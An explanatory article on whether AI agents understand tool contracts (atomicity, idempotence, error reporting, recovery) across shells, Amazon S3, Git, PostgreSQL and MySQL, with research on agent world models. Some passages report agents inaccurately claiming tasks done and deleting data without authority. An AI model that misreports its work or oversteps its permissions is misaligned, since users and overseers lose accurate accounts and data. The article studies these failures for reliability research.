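# Whether AI agents know how their tools behave in shells, object stores, version control and databases

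## What it means for an agent to have an accurate model of a tool

An AI agent is a language model that acts in a loop: it calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to call next. An agent can move and delete files through a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. It can also put files into an object store (cloud storage that keeps each file as a separate item under a name), record code changes with a version control system such as Git, or alter rows in a database. The language model uses all four in much the same way, by sending text and getting text back, but they follow different rules. A database can guarantee that a group of changes happens completely or not at all, while a shell command that copies a thousand files can stop after four hundred and leave those copies in place.

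An agent that does not know such rules may charge a customer twice or treat a partial copy as complete. When judging what agents know, it is easy to confuse what a language model can state about a tool, what it does with the tool, and what nobody in its position could have known. A model may explain a command correctly and then misuse it. An agent that makes no mistakes may still do damage if the tool gives it no way to find out what happened.

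### The loop

A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools and details of the agent's environment, such as the current folder and the folders it may write to. The model then outputs either an answer for the user or a tool call. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model writes a closing message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". That message ends the turn whether or not the file exists.

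The description of Codex's shell tool begins "Runs a shell command and returns its output". This one description has to cover every command on the machine, so most of what the agent expects from a particular command must come from the model's training or from what it reads as it works. The result is also text: ordinary output, error messages, and an exit code, which is a number that indicates whether the program succeeded or failed. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, distinguishes the harness from the runtime, which is the environment of files, processes and permissions where a command takes effect. The language model has no direct view of the runtime.

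A booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked when it is not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses this case to distinguish a run's transcript from its outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. Grading by the outcome is a final-state check, and an agent's own report is a poor substitute for it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Jiapeng Li (2026) tested nine language models in 25,930 episodes of simulated office work with injected faults such as lost replies. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes that produced a duplicate effect.

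### States, actions and reports

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's surroundings as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting without seeing the whole situation. For a company's workspace, the state *s* would include millions of files, settings and logs. When the agent takes an action *a*, a transition function T(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state *s′*, and an observation function Ω(*o* | *s′*) gives the probability that the agent then receives the observation *o*.

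For convenience they fold the two functions into one:

P(*o* | *s*, *a*) = ∫ Ω(*o* | *s′*) T(d*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The result gives the probability of each possible report from the tool, but averages over the possible next states. That suits the aim of predicting the text an agent would see without running the command, but it isn't enough to judge whether an agent understands the tool. Such a predictor could correctly give a one in a hundred chance that a payment request times out, yet contain no information about whether the customer has paid.

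A tool model here is an agent's set of expectations about a tool. It maps a state and an action to the possible pairs of next state and report, M(*s′*, *o* | *s*, *a*), because the two have to be kept together. The tool contract is what the tool guarantees about its effects, its errors, repeated calls and the visibility of changes, whether or not anybody has written it down. An agent's tool model is accurate to the extent that it matches the contract, including the places where the contract guarantees nothing.

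A tool model can be accurate in this sense without being certain. If a timeout can mean two things, a model that allows only one is wrong, even when that one turns out to be the case. The agent needs to represent only the parts of the state that bear on what it is about to do, not millions of files. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026), a proposal for evaluating agents, counts information as part of an agent's world model only when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. A fact about a command would not qualify if it appeared in the agent's quiz answers but never affected which commands the agent ran.

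### One deleted file

Suppose an agent runs one command to delete `report.csv` from a network drive. The operating system sends a removal request to the file server, and the server removes the file, but the network drops its reply. After a while without a reply, the operating system sends the request again. The file is already gone, so the server returns an error. The agent sees a message that there is no such file, even though its command worked.

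*NFS Version 3 Protocol Specification* (Callaghan, 1995), which describes a widely used protocol for network drives, states the problem with repeating a request: "a file can be removed only once". Most servers therefore cache recent requests, so that a repeated request gets the original answer. But servers usually keep the cache in memory, where a crash erases it, and a cache that is too small can drop an entry before the repeat arrives. Oracle's *Exactly-Once Semantics* describes a more reliable cache, which ensures that a removal runs only once even if the network fails briefly.

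Reading the documentation does not necessarily help. The Open Group's *NFSPROC REMOVE* (1998), which specifies the same kind of removal request, states that any reply other than success means the file was not removed. An agent that relied on that statement would draw the wrong conclusion here. By contrast, the bugs section of the Linux manual page *rename(2)* warns programmers not to assume that a failed rename on this type of network drive left the file under its old name.

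An accurate tool model for this deletion contains at least three pairs of outcome and report: file gone and success reported, file gone and error reported, and file still there and error reported. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 such deletions end in the first way, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. Before the call, the agent can be almost sure that the file will be deleted. After an error, the probability that the file is gone is 4 / (4 + 6), or 40%. The agent could usually find out by listing the folder. A query like this, made after a write to check whether it took effect, is called a read-back. An agent whose tool model lacks the second pair has no reason to do a read-back, because it takes any error to mean that the file is still there. It might decide that it had mistyped the name and look for a similar file to delete.

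Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) distinguish two channels in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability under Non-Atomic Failures*. An action changes the world through the effect channel, and the agent learns what happened through the response channel. Either can fail without the other. In the reverse of the deleted-file example, a service may return a success code after carrying out only part of a compound request.

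### The vocabulary of tool contracts

Database and network engineers have names for the properties that decide which pairs of effect and report are possible.

An operation is atomic if it takes effect completely or not at all. Renaming a finished draft over an old file on a Linux machine is atomic, because other programs find either the old file or the new one under that name and never find it missing. Dragging a folder of photographs onto a memory stick is not atomic, because pulling the stick out halfway leaves some of the photographs on it. Databases can also make a group of operations atomic. *Transactions*, from the manual for the PostgreSQL database, describes a transaction as several steps bundled into "a single, all-or-nothing operation" and gives a bank payment as an example. If a failure stops the payment partway, none of its steps affect the database.

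Mansoor and colleagues use "atomic" more strictly, applying it to a tool only if its response faithfully reflects the change in the world. By that standard, a payment that went through in full but whose confirmation got lost is not atomic. The database sense is more useful for studying agents because it separates what happened from what the agent was told.

An idempotent operation has the same effect whether the agent does it once or several times. Setting an alarm for seven o'clock is idempotent, but pressing "add to basket" usually is not. Sources disagree about deletion because they define idempotence differently. For web requests, only the intended effect on the server has to stay the same, so MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, classes deletion requests as idempotent, although the first is likely to return code 200 (success) and the next 404 (not found). Callaghan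 requires equivalent results and counts removing a file as not idempotent, because a second removal fails. In terms of effects alone, deletion is idempotent as long as nobody creates a new file under the old name between the two attempts. Many services make other requests safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a label sent with the request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the agent repeats it.

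Isolation is how well a database keeps simultaneous transactions from seeing or disturbing each other's work. Suppose one program adds up a family's bank balances while another moves $100 from savings to the current account. Without isolation, the first program may read the savings after the withdrawal and the current account before the deposit, and its total will be $100 short. The named levels of isolation differ in what can go wrong. PostgreSQL defines a "dirty read" as one in which a transaction reads data that another has written but not yet committed. In a "nonrepeatable read", a transaction reads the same data twice and finds that another has changed it in between.

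Under eventual consistency, a read may return old data for some time after a write. Li built this case into the simulated office, where search results for sent mail lag by 120 seconds. An agent that searches for a message too soon after sending it won't find it, even though the message has already gone out.

An ambiguous outcome is a response that does not show whether the operation took effect. For example, a customer clicks "pay", and the page hangs and then displays a timeout. The request may never have arrived, or the payment may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The request may also still be in transit and take effect after the customer has stopped waiting, which is called a late commit. Even a very intelligent agent cannot tell which of these is the case from the timeout message alone.

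### Four ways to arrive at the same bad action

Suppose an agent assigned to free disk space runs a shell command that deletes a folder called `archive`, and the owner loses five years of photographs.

The agent may not have known that the shell command deletes a folder outright. It expected the folder to go to a recycle bin, as it would have if someone had dragged it there with a mouse.

The agent may instead have known the rule and not applied it. In that case, the same language model would have explained that the command cannot be undone if asked about it on its own. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives a clear example with a different rule. It told language models that a request had timed out and stated in the prompt how the service treated idempotency keys. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, retried with the correct key in 40 of 40 decisions. When the prompt also displayed an invalid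 key, Luna used the correct one in only 10 of 40 decisions if the invalid key was described as a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 if it was described as an "Alternative key string". Two sibling models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly throughout. The rule was in the prompt every time, so ignorance of it cannot explain the difference. However, the label may have misled Luna about which key was valid, which is not quite the same as neglecting the rule. The experiment also covered only four small tasks, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off.

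The agent may also have known the rule and applied it, but been wrong about the current state. For example, it may have believed that a backup had finished, or that it was working in a different folder that had its own `archive`. Codex's harness tells the model the current folder at the start and adds a message when the folder changes, but in a long session it also replaces the history with a shorter version, which can omit details. Other people and programs can also change the state after the agent has checked it. One more query would prevent some of these errors, but it makes little sense to count an error against the agent's knowledge if no query available to it would have returned the missing fact.

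Finally, the agent may have known that deletion was permanent and what the folder held, but deleted it without authority. In that case, a better model of the tool would not have saved the photographs, because permission is not a fact about how a command works. Codex's harness supplies permissions separately, in a message that sets out file and network access and when to ask the user for approval. Bolin notes that the sandbox restricts only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools users connect from other servers have to enforce their own limits. An agent's ability to do something is therefore poor evidence that it is allowed to.

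In all four cases, the log contains the same command and the same folder is missing from the disk. Upreti and colleagues argue more generally that task-completion scores don't show which part of an agent's loop failed, and they expect agents with equal scores to fail in different ways once deployed. They have not yet built the benchmark that would test this. But the reasoning holds for a single failure, because when four different causes would produce the same observation, we can't tell from that observation which one occurred.

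To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can keep the task fixed and change one thing at a time. If the deletions continue after the prompt states the rule, ignorance of the rule was not the only cause. If they stop, the agent may have learned the rule from the prompt or only been reminded of it, so the experimenter also needs to have asked about the rule beforehand. Supplying the true contents of the folder tests whether the agent had a wrong belief about its state. An explicit prohibition tests whether the agent respects authority, provided it has shown that it understands the command. Each version needs repeated runs because the same language model may act differently from one attempt to the next.

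Successes are no easier to interpret, because a wrong decision can still produce the right result. Liu and colleagues replayed every decision in three possible situations consistent with what the model had seen: the original request had failed permanently, was still running, or had succeeded without the result being visible yet. Luna's 40 decisions with the "Candidate recovery key" in view gave 120 replays, and 41 of them ended with exactly the intended result and the recovery marked complete. A check of the final state alone would have passed all 41, but 11 came from retries with the invalid key, which did no harm only because the original request had failed.

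None of the four causes applies when the agent did not take the bad action. For example, a harness may repeat a timed-out payment call without notifying the language model, so the customer pays twice although the model made only one call.

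## How the same operation differs in a shell, an object store, Git and a database

Suppose an agent has to replace a shop's March report with the April one. The report has three parts, sales, costs and profit, which were 100, 60 and 40 in March and 120, 90 and 30 in April. The agent's program replaces sales, then costs, and stops before it replaces profit. If the two replacements stay in place, the report now shows April's sales of 120 and costs of 90 with March's profit of 40, when the profit should be 30.

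Whether anyone can read this mixed report depends on the system that holds it and the commands the agent chose. Even in a database, three separate updates leave the same mixture under default settings. A shell can switch all three files in one step if the agent prepares for it.

### In a shell

Say the three parts are files in a folder called `report`, and the agent has written the April versions in a folder called `staging`. It runs `mv` once for each file to replace the old version with the new one. On Linux and similar systems, `mv` first tries the operating system's rename function. The POSIX standard (The Open Group, 2024) requires this function to be atomic, but the three moves are separate operations. After the crash, `report` holds April sales, April costs and March profit, and the April profit file is still in `staging`.

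A program that reads the folder at this point gets the mixed report. Even without a crash, a program could get a mixture by opening the sales file before the agent's first move and the costs file after the second. A program that already had the March sales file open can keep reading the March figures, because the system keeps the contents of a replaced file until every program has closed it.

Copying over an existing file is less safe than moving a file over it, because `cp` normally empties the existing file before filling it. A program reading the file in the meantime can find it empty or incomplete, and a crash can leave it that way. Redirecting output into a file with `>` also empties the file first. Running `sort sales.csv > sales.csv` to sort a file in place therefore leaves it empty, because the shell empties the file before `sort` reads it, and the command still returns an exit code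 of zero.

Even `mv` loses its guarantee if `staging` and `report` are on different file systems, such as a temporary folder and a mounted network drive. The rename function then fails with the error EXDEV, and `mv` copies the file and deletes the original instead. During the copy, a reader may find only part of a file, or no file at all. The agent types the same command and, if the copy succeeds, sees the same empty output. It could have checked beforehand by running `df` on both folders, which shows the file system each one is on.

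The agent can replace all three files at once by using a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another path. It puts each month's files in their own folder and has readers open the report through a link called `current`. The rename function acts on the link itself, so renaming a new link over `current` switches the whole report in a single step. But plain `mv new current` follows the old link and puts the new one inside the March folder. GNU `mv`, the usual version on Linux, needs the option `-T` to replace the link. Renaming the April folder directly over the March folder doesn't work because the rename function can't replace a folder that has files in it.

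The standard is less clear about failures. One passage from The Open Group requires a failed rename to leave both files unchanged, while another makes an exception for physical input or output errors. If both names already refer to the same file, the function reports success but leaves both names in place.

Links also affect deletion. On Linux, `rm -r` removes a symbolic link it finds inside a folder without touching the files the link points to. Windows has a similar entry called a junction, which makes one folder appear inside another. In a recursive delete, some Windows programs have removed only the junction, while others have treated it as an ordinary folder and emptied the folder it points to. If `staging` contained a junction, an agent that cleaned up that folder with the second kind of program could destroy files stored elsewhere, and the path in its command would not show this.

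Before running a command, the shell replaces each variable in it with the variable's value. If the variable `STAGING` has no value, `rm -rf "$STAGING"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything on the machine that the agent has permission to delete. GNU `rm`'s safeguard against removing the root folder `/` doesn't prevent this, because the shell has already expanded `/*` into a list of the folders inside it. The risk is greater with a harness that starts a new shell for every tool call, since a variable set in one call no longer exists in the next. Writing `${STAGING:?}` instead makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is unset or empty.

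A command can return a success code when something has failed, or a failure code when nothing has gone wrong. In a pipeline, where each program passes its output to the next, the shell normally returns only the last program's exit code. An agent that runs `make-report | tail -20` to keep the output short gets the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even if `make-report` has crashed. The setting `pipefail`, which became part of POSIX in the 2024 edition, fixes this. Three moves on one line, separated by semicolons, also return only the exit code of the third. By contrast, `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the agent wanted. If the operating system kills the agent's program, the shell usually returns 137, which doesn't show how many of the three moves finished.

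### In an object store

Amazon S3, the object store of Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps objects in containers called buckets. Each object has a key, which is its full name, such as `report/sales.csv`. The S3 console, a website for managing buckets, displays this object in a folder called `report`, but in an ordinary bucket the folder is only a prefix, the beginning shared by the keys of the objects in it. According to AWS's *Organizing objects in the Amazon S3 console by using folders*, people can create and delete these folders in the console but can't rename them.

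If the agent uploads the April files directly over the March ones, each upload is atomic. AWS's *What is Amazon S3?* guarantees that a simultaneous reader gets either the old data or the new data for a key, and never part of each. It also rules out atomic updates across several keys, so the crash leaves the same mixture as in the shell. S3 improves on `cp` only in that the March profit file stays whole if the program crashes while uploading the April version.

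Clients usually upload large files in parts, and S3 creates the object only when the client tells it to combine them. If the client crashes before then, the uploaded parts remain in storage and still cost money. They don't appear among the bucket's objects, and the console doesn't count them in a folder's size, so an agent that checked either place would not find them.

Uploading to `staging/` first and then moving the files is more complicated, because an ordinary S3 bucket has no move operation. AWS's *Copying, moving, and renaming objects* describes moving and renaming as a copy followed by a deletion. Three moves therefore take six requests, and the program can stop between any two of them. If it stops after copying the costs file but before deleting the original, the April costs exist under both keys. An agent that later looked in `staging/` would find costs and profit and might reasonably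 conclude that only sales had reached its destination.

AWS's reference page *CopyObject* warns that the reply to a copy request can contain an error even when it has the success code 200. The code means only that S3 has accepted the copy, not that the copy is complete. Amazon's client libraries handle these errors, but an agent that sends web requests directly has to check the reply itself. If it deletes the original as soon as it sees 200, it may be deleting the only complete version.

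AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports atomic renaming of objects* (2025) announced a true rename for S3 in June 2025, but most buckets don't have it. AWS's *Renaming objects in directory buckets* restricts the operation to Express One Zone, a fast storage class found only in directory buckets, one of S3's four bucket types. Some directory buckets use a different class, so the bucket type isn't always enough to tell whether rename is available. The rename usually takes milliseconds whatever the object's size, but it works on one object at a time and rejects keys that end in a slash, so it cannot rename a folder. The three files would still need three renames, and the program could still stop after the second.

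The new rename is safe to repeat with a client token. AWS's *RenameObject* describes this token as an idempotency key, and a repeat with the same token but different parameters fails. The page calls the resulting error both `IdempotentParameterMismatch` and `IdempotencyParameterMismatch`, so a program that checks for only one name may miss it. Renaming an object to a name already in use fails in the console, but the same operation sent as a direct request overwrites the existing object unless the request includes a condition that prevents this.

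An agent may also have learned outdated rules about S3. S3 began with eventual consistency, but in December 2020 AWS announced that it had moved to strong consistency (*Amazon S3 now delivers strong read-after-write consistency automatically for all applications*, 2020). Any read or listing that starts after a successful upload now reflects that upload. Plenty of older text about S3 is still online, though, and an agent that had learned from it might distrust a reliable read-back.

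The old rule still applies to bucket settings. AWS recommends waiting 15 minutes after first turning on versioning before writing or deleting anything. Versioning keeps old copies of objects, so a careful agent might turn it on just before a risky change. If the agent then made the change immediately, the protection might not be in place yet.

S3 doesn't lock objects, so if two programs upload to the same key at the same time, the upload with the later timestamp wins. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports conditional writes* (2024) announced in August 2024 that programs could attach a condition to an upload. With `If-None-Match`, S3 creates the object only if the key is free. With `If-Match`, it accepts the upload only if the existing object's tag is the same as when the program last read the object. According to AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes*, a failed condition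 returns code 412. A simultaneous change can also return 409 or 404, in which case the program should retry the upload.

Making a request conditional prevents a second effect, but it does not make the reply easier to interpret. If the agent uploads the profit file on condition that the key is free, and the upload succeeds but the network drops the reply, an automatic retry can return an error, as with the deleted file on the network drive. Amazon's client library sends the request again and gets a 412, which looks as if another writer had already created an object at that key. To find out whether its own upload succeeded, the agent would have to read the object and compare the contents with its own file.

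Conditions can also help with the three-file problem. The agent uploads the April files under a new prefix, `report/april/`, and then overwrites a small pointer object, `report/current`, which contains the name of the prefix to use. The overwrite is atomic, and with `If-Match` it fails if another program has changed the pointer since the agent read it. If the agent crashes after uploading the second file, readers still follow the pointer to the March report. As with the symbolic link, this works only if every reader starts at the pointer.

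Deleting the wrong key in S3 may produce no error. AWS's *DeleteObjects* specifies that S3 reports a key as deleted even if it doesn't exist. If an agent mistypes `report/sales.csv` as `reports/sales.csv`, it gets confirmation that the file is gone, whereas plain `rm` would have returned an error. One request can delete up to 1,000 objects. S3 processes each key separately and returns status 200 even if some deletions failed, listing the errors inside the reply. One sample reply in the documentation mistakenly combines a successful deletion with the code 400, for a bad request.

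Whether a deleted S3 object can be recovered depends on the bucket's versioning setting. AWS's *Retaining multiple versions of objects with S3 Versioning* explains that versioning is off by default. When it is on, deleting an object only adds a marker that hides it, and overwriting an object keeps the old data as an earlier version. Removing the marker restores the object, but a delete request that names a specific version permanently removes that version. If the owner suspends versioning, a delete request that names no version adds a marker but also removes any version that S3 stored without a version number, according to AWS's *Deleting objects from versioning-suspended buckets*. An agent therefore cannot infer from a delete marker in the reply that the old data still exists.

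The buckets that offer atomic rename do not support versioning. CoreWeave, a cloud company, made a similar trade-off when it added a rename operation to its own S3-compatible store in January 2026. The operation is unavailable in any bucket that has versioning on or has ever had it on (CoreWeave, 2026). An agent therefore cannot assume that mistakes are easier to undo in a store with more file-like operations.

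### In Git

Git keeps several copies of a project, and a command may change one without changing the others. The working tree is the folder of ordinary files that people edit. The index lists the file versions that will go into the next commit, which is a saved snapshot of the whole project. Git stores snapshots and file contents as objects that never change once written. A reference, such as a branch or a tag, is a name that points to one of these objects, usually a commit. The reflog is a local record of where each reference pointed in the past.

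If the agent edits the three report files in the working tree and dies after the second, the result is the same mixture as in the shell, because these are ordinary files. But the last commit still contains the complete March report, and anyone who reads the branch sees only that. The command `git status` lists the two changed files, and `git restore .` brings back the March versions, as long as the agent hasn't staged the new ones.

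The commit makes the three changes atomic. Git first stores the new objects and then moves the branch to the new commit, so a reader of the branch finds either all of March or all of April. A crash before the branch moves leaves some harmless unused objects. However, Git does not check that all three parts of the report have been updated. If the agent had added sales and costs to the index before it stopped, a second agent that ran `git commit` would save the mixture of March and April data as a permanent snapshot.

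A crash inside Git may leave a file called `index.lock`, which makes later commands fail. Deleting the file solves the problem only if no other Git process is running. Commands that write to the working tree, such as `git switch`, change files one at a time. A program that reads the folder while Git is updating it can read April's sales figures with March's profit figures, even though each branch is internally consistent.

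`git reset --hard` moves the current branch to a chosen commit and makes the index and tracked files match it. Commits that drop off the branch this way are usually recoverable through the reflog for 30 days by default. But if the user had edited `sales.csv` without adding or committing the changes, Git has no copy of them, and the hard reset destroys them.

A hard reset normally leaves a file alone if Git has never tracked it, but it deletes a new file that the agent has added to the index and not committed. Adding the file stores its contents as an object, so an expert can usually recover them with `git fsck --lost-found` for about two weeks, though without the file's name. `git clean` deletes untracked files and leaves tracked ones alone. By default it requires the option `-f`, and with `-x` it also deletes the files that the project has told Git to ignore, which often include passwords,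 local settings and small databases. Git can't restore any of these. The option `-n` lists what a clean would delete without deleting it.

An agent that runs both commands to restore a fresh copy of the project will probably succeed and leave the project's history intact. Everything lost was never part of that history, so a final-state check of the commits alone would miss the loss.

Other people see the April report only after a push, which sends commits to a shared server and moves references there. In the notation in Git's manual, `main:other` updates the server's `other` branch from the local `main`. A plus sign in front, as in `+main:other`, forces the update even if it discards other people's commits. Leaving out the first name, as in `:other`, deletes the branch on the server.

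If the agent pushes the branch `main` and the tag `april-report` together, the server may by default accept one and reject the other. With `--atomic`, the server either accepts both or rejects both. According to the documentation included with the change to Git's *push.c* that added the option, the push fails if the server does not support it. This is sensible, because an agent that asks for an atomic push then gets an error rather than a partial push.

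A failing exit code from a push doesn't always mean that the server is unchanged. In one of Git's tests, the receiving program creates a new branch and then exits with an error. The client lists the branch as created, then prints "failed to push some refs" and exits with an error too. An agent that relied on the exit code would wrongly conclude that the branch didn't exist. Repeating the push is harmless as long as nobody has moved the branch in between, and `git ls-remote` shows where the server's references now point.

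### In a database

In a database, the report could be a table with three rows. If the agent opens a transaction, updates all three rows and commits, other users see the March figures until the commit and the April figures after it. If the agent's program crashes after the second update, the server detects the broken connection and cancels the transaction, so all three rows still hold the March figures.

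The agent has to ask for this, though. PostgreSQL and MySQL, the other widely used open-source database, both treat each statement as its own transaction unless the client opens a larger one. If a crash follows the second of three plain updates, the database is left with sales of 120, costs of 90 and a profit of 40, just as in the shell. The grouping also depends on how the agent sends the statements. With `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line client, three updates in a single `-c` argument form one transaction, but the same updates in a script file form three unless the script or an option groups them.

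A transaction also belongs to one connection. If a harness opens a new connection for every tool call, an agent can send `BEGIN` in one call and the updates in the next three, and get a success message each time. But the transaction ends when the first connection closes, so each update commits separately. Although the agent followed the standard procedure, its updates aren't protected by a transaction, and it would discover this only when it tried to roll back.

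The two databases differ on schema changes, which alter a table's structure, not its contents. Suppose the April report needs a currency column. In PostgreSQL, the agent can add it inside the same transaction, and if anything goes wrong, a rollback removes the column and restores the figures. A few operations, such as creating a database, fail with an error if the agent tries to run them inside a transaction.

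MySQL accepts the same sequence of commands but silently commits the open transaction before it adds the column. If the agent updates sales and costs, adds the column and then crashes, the two April figures are already permanent. A rollback at this point returns no error and undoes nothing. Recent versions of MySQL offer what its developers call atomic schema changes, but each change is atomic only by itself and still can't be part of a larger transaction. An agent that knew the phrase but not its definition would wrongly conclude that a schema change can be rolled back with the rest of a transaction.

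Errors also have different consequences inside a transaction. Suppose the second update fails because of a mistyped column name, and the agent's script continues to the third update and the commit. PostgreSQL then ignores every command until the transaction ends and returns `ROLLBACK` in response to the final `COMMIT`. All three rows keep their March figures. If the script ran from a file through `psql` with default settings, the exit code is still zero, so an agent that checked only the exit code would conclude that the report had been updated.

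In MySQL, most errors cancel only the statement that caused them. The transaction stays open, the third update works, and the commit saves it along with the first. The report now has April sales, March costs and April profit, a combination that a crash after the second update could not have produced. MySQL's command-line client normally prevents this by stopping a script at the first error, but a program that catches the error and continues can still save the mismatched report. In a deadlock, where two transactions each wait for the other, MySQL instead cancels the whole transaction. If the program continues after that, only the third update takes effect.

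The default isolation level determines what a simultaneous reader gets. Suppose the reader opens a transaction and fetches the three rows one at a time, and the agent commits the April report just after the reader has fetched sales. PostgreSQL by default gives each statement the latest committed data, so the reader gets 100, 90 and 30, a mix of the old and new reports, even though the agent did everything correctly. MySQL by default gives the reader the data as it stood at the first read, so the reader gets 100, 60 and 40. Fetching all three rows in one statement gives a consistent report in both databases.

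At the repeatable read level, MySQL's stable snapshot covers only ordinary reads. If a transaction then updates a row, MySQL applies the update to the latest committed version, which may contain values the transaction has not seen. PostgreSQL has a similar level with the same name, but it returns an error if a transaction tries to update a row that has changed since the transaction began. An agent that applied what it had learned about repeatable read in one system to the other would have a wrong tool model.

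In a database, an update that sets sales to 120 is idempotent, but one that adds 20 to the old figure is not. After an update, PostgreSQL reports how many rows matched the request, while MySQL by default reports how many rows changed. If an agent repeats an update that has already set one row's sales to 120, PostgreSQL reports one row and MySQL reports none, so an agent using MySQL might conclude that the row does not exist.

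In both databases, if the reply to a commit is lost, the agent doesn't know whether the transaction committed. It can read the rows back, but this may not settle the question if other users are changing them too. In PostgreSQL, an agent that noted its transaction's number beforehand can check more directly by asking the server whether that transaction committed. Neither database has a command to undo a committed deletion, so recovery depends on backups and on whether the operators kept the logs needed to replay changes up to a chosen moment.

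### The rules side by side

With default settings, and with local files in the shell's case, the rules compare as follows.

| | Shell | Amazon S3 | Git | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atomicity** | One rename within a file system; not a copy or a group of files | One object; never a group | One commit on a branch; several references only with `--atomic` | A whole transaction, including most schema changes | A whole transaction, but a schema change commits everything before it |
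| **Safe repetition** | A second `mv` fails because the source has gone; appending adds the text twice | The same upload is safe if nobody else has written in between; a conditional one may return 412 | A second push changes nothing if the branch hasn't moved | Setting a value is safe; adding to it is not | As in PostgreSQL, but a repeated update may report zero rows |
| **Visibility** | At once, file by file | At once for objects; bucket settings may lag | Local until a push | After the commit; a later statement may see newer data | After the commit; a transaction's ordinary reads keep to one picture |
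| **Error reporting** | Exit code, from the last program only in a pipeline | Status code, but 200 may contain errors and a missing key counts as deleted | Exit code and a line for each reference; a push may take effect and still report failure | An error blocks the rest of the transaction, and `COMMIT` cancels it | Most errors cancel one statement, and `COMMIT` saves the rest |
| **Recovery after deletion** | Backups only, after `rm` | Earlier versions, if versioning was on | Committed work through the reflog; nothing for files Git never stored | Rollback before the commit, backups after it | As in PostgreSQL, but no rollback for a dropped table |

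## Three views of where knowledge of tools should sit

An agent replacing the same report in all five systems would need five sets of rules, and researchers disagree about where those rules should sit. The competence view is that a capable model picks them up as a by-product of learning to do its work. The explicit-model view is that a competent model still has gaps in its knowledge, so developers should train models to predict what commands do, or write the effects down. The contract view is that the tools and the software that runs them should provide the guarantees, because the agent often can't see what happened.

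### Accurate models as a by-product of competence

The main support for the competence view is a theorem that Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025): any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. They were arguing against a tradition associated with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model and that an agent can behave intelligently just by looking and reacting. For an agent with tools, that would mean running a command and reading the result without having predicted it.

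In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that stay fixed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so a δ of 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent. Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

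|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof gives the agent a choice of bets. Suppose an upload succeeds 70% of the time and the agent must try it ten times. Before it starts, it chooses between two goals, "at most *r* uploads succeed" and "more than *r* uploads succeed", and its first action shows which it chose. If *r* is 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, so a good agent chooses "more than six". If *r* is 7, the chance of at most seven is 62%, so it switches to "at most seven". The switch at seven out of ten shows that the agent acts as if the upload succeeds about 70% of the time. A longer series gives a more precise estimate. A less reliable agent may switch too early or too late, so the error also depends on δ.

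Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's conditions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests the result doesn't depend on near-perfect competence, at least in a small environment that the agent can see in full.

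Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. It could choose the right command every time without knowing how often that command fails.

The theorem shows that the information is present in an agent's choices, but it implies nothing about what the agent can say. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, and the theorem doesn't show that today's language models meet its conditions.

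### Rare failures and hidden states

The theorem is weakest for rare events. If an agent handles goals of up to 101 sub-goals with a δ of 0.1, the maximum error for the upload that succeeds 70% of the time is about 0.07, which is fairly accurate. For a copy that stops halfway one time in a hundred, the maximum error is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. The agent could therefore meet the standard while acting as if copies never stopped halfway. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001 for the copy would require goals of about 22,000 sub-goals. Many of the rules that cause trouble with tools concern rare events, such as a crash between two file moves or a lost reply.

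*World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that if an agent falls short of the required standard on some of its goals, a different model of the environment can explain the same choices. The paper therefore certifies accuracy only for particular transitions where the agent is nearly optimal, typically ones that important decisions depend on. For a coding agent, these would probably include saving a file, but might not include a crash halfway through saving.

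The original theorem assumes that there are no hidden states. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. However, the goals must refer to the true state of the world, as in "the customer has paid once". If they refer only to what the agent observes, as in "the tool reported success", an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, it does not need to know them.

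This suggests that how developers grade agents affects what the agents have to learn about their tools. An agent trained with final-state checks has some reason to learn how often a timeout hides a completed payment, whereas one trained to obtain success messages needs to learn only when those messages appear.

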